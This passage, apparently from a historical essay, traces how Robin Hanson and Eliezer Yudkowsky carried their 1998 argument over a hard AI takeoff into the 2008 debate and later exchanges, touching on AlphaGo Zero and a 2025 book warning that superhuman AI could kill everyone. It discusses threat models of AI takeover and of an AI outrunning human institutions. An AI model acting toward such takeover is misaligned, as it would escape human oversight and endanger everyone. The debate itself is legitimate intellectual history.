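Yudkowsky's forecast of a hard takeoff barely changed between 1998 and 2008, but he went from wanting one as soon as possible to fearing one. This is some evidence against the suspicion that he believed in a hard takeoff because he wanted it to happen, although people can also hold on to a forecast out of habit.

### Continuation or anticipation

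Neither man refers to the 1998 exchange in the first thirteen posts of the book, and some passages suggest that they had forgotten much of it. Yudkowsky wrote that he was surprised when Hanson, at Oxford, proposed checking the predictions of Yudkowsky's theory against past growth curves, "because I'd never thought of that at all". Yet Hanson had asked him about evidence in September 1998, written the theory out as a function and discussed with him whether that function was convex.

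Hanson also returned to points he had made in 1998. That year he had asked why he could find no published, coherent analysis in favour of explosive growth. In 2008 he complained that earlier descriptions of a hard takeoff were "pretty hand-wavy", and asked Yudkowsky to name the best one so that he could criticise it. For his fossil dates he cited his own manuscript from 23 September 1998, the day before he had called Yudkowsky's reasoning about feedback muddled.

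Yudkowsky mentioned his earlier views but didn't name any of the old posts. He wrote that he used to talk about Moore's law and Moravec's dates for human-equivalent hardware, in a distant time that felt like a different person's life. In "Recursive Self-Improvement" he quoted the question of what happens to the doubling of computer power once computers do the research, and said it now sounded "horrifyingly naive". That idea was behind the scenario in *Staring into the Singularity* that Hanson had criticised on the list.

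In the 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly continued an argument they had not settled in 1998. By 28 September 1998, Hanson had already told Yudkowsky that they seemed to be "going in circles". Saying that the 1998 exchange prefigured the 2008 debate would be misleading, because it suggests that different people reached the same ideas independently. That the two still disagreed in the same way ten years later is not extra evidence for either of them.

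Sandberg had wanted to compare the speed of invention with the speed at which knowledge spreads, and Hanson's list of factors in 2008 was a more detailed attempt at the same problem. Sullivan had pointed out that computers already helped to design computers. A reader made the same objection to Yudkowsky in 2008, describing Moore's law as the product of a self-improving computer industry. The reader thought the remaining change would come when the process no longer involved people and could run at full speed. Hanson's use of Engelbart was the most developed form of Sullivan's point. Yudkowsky was irritated by how many people denied that self-improving AI would be anything new, but his distinction between the protected level and everything else was a serious answer to them.

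More's objections had less influence on the opening posts. He had emphasised that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slow organisations. Yudkowsky dismissed this in a sentence, saying that such an AI would not need to cooperate with large societies of equals who had different goals. Hanson relied instead on competition and the sharing of knowledge, which can limit a leader even when institutions move quickly. He left out the useful point that slow institutions can delay an AI's effects on the world whether or not it has competitors.

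### What the two men have said since

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm, and Hanson wrote about the dispute again that year and in 2013. Yudkowsky complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing a different set of past cases and nobody can show which set is right. He had made nearly the same complaint in 1998, when he wrote of "battling analogies". Yudkowsky's 2013 paper took up Hanson's old question about the shape of the curve.

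In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself, and within days it was stronger than the version that had beaten the human champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side, because the program played better without centuries of human knowledge of the game. He wrote that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's view than his own was. Hanson replied that a narrow game was a poor test. He was looking for a single system that suddenly became much better at a very wide range of useful work.

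Hanson and Yudkowsky were each defending a view he had held in 1998. Yudkowsky thought a simple, general method could replace a large store of knowledge, while Hanson thought broad ability required one. AlphaGo Zero supports Yudkowsky's view for subjects where a program can generate its own practice and check the result. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so AlphaGo Zero could not show whether such a method would also work for running a company or planning research.

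*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky published with Nate Soares in 2025, argues that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. That conclusion does not require an AI to improve itself in hours. If people cannot give an AI the right goals, one that takes several years to become superhuman could be just as dangerous in the end, though people would have more time to notice the danger and stop.

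Hanson still doubts that one AI will suddenly surpass the rest of the world. He has also come to describe AIs as humanity's descendants, whose values will change much as human values have changed across generations. He therefore objects to treating every difference between their values and ours as a disaster. He and Yudkowsky could now agree about the speed of a takeoff and still disagree about whether to allow one.
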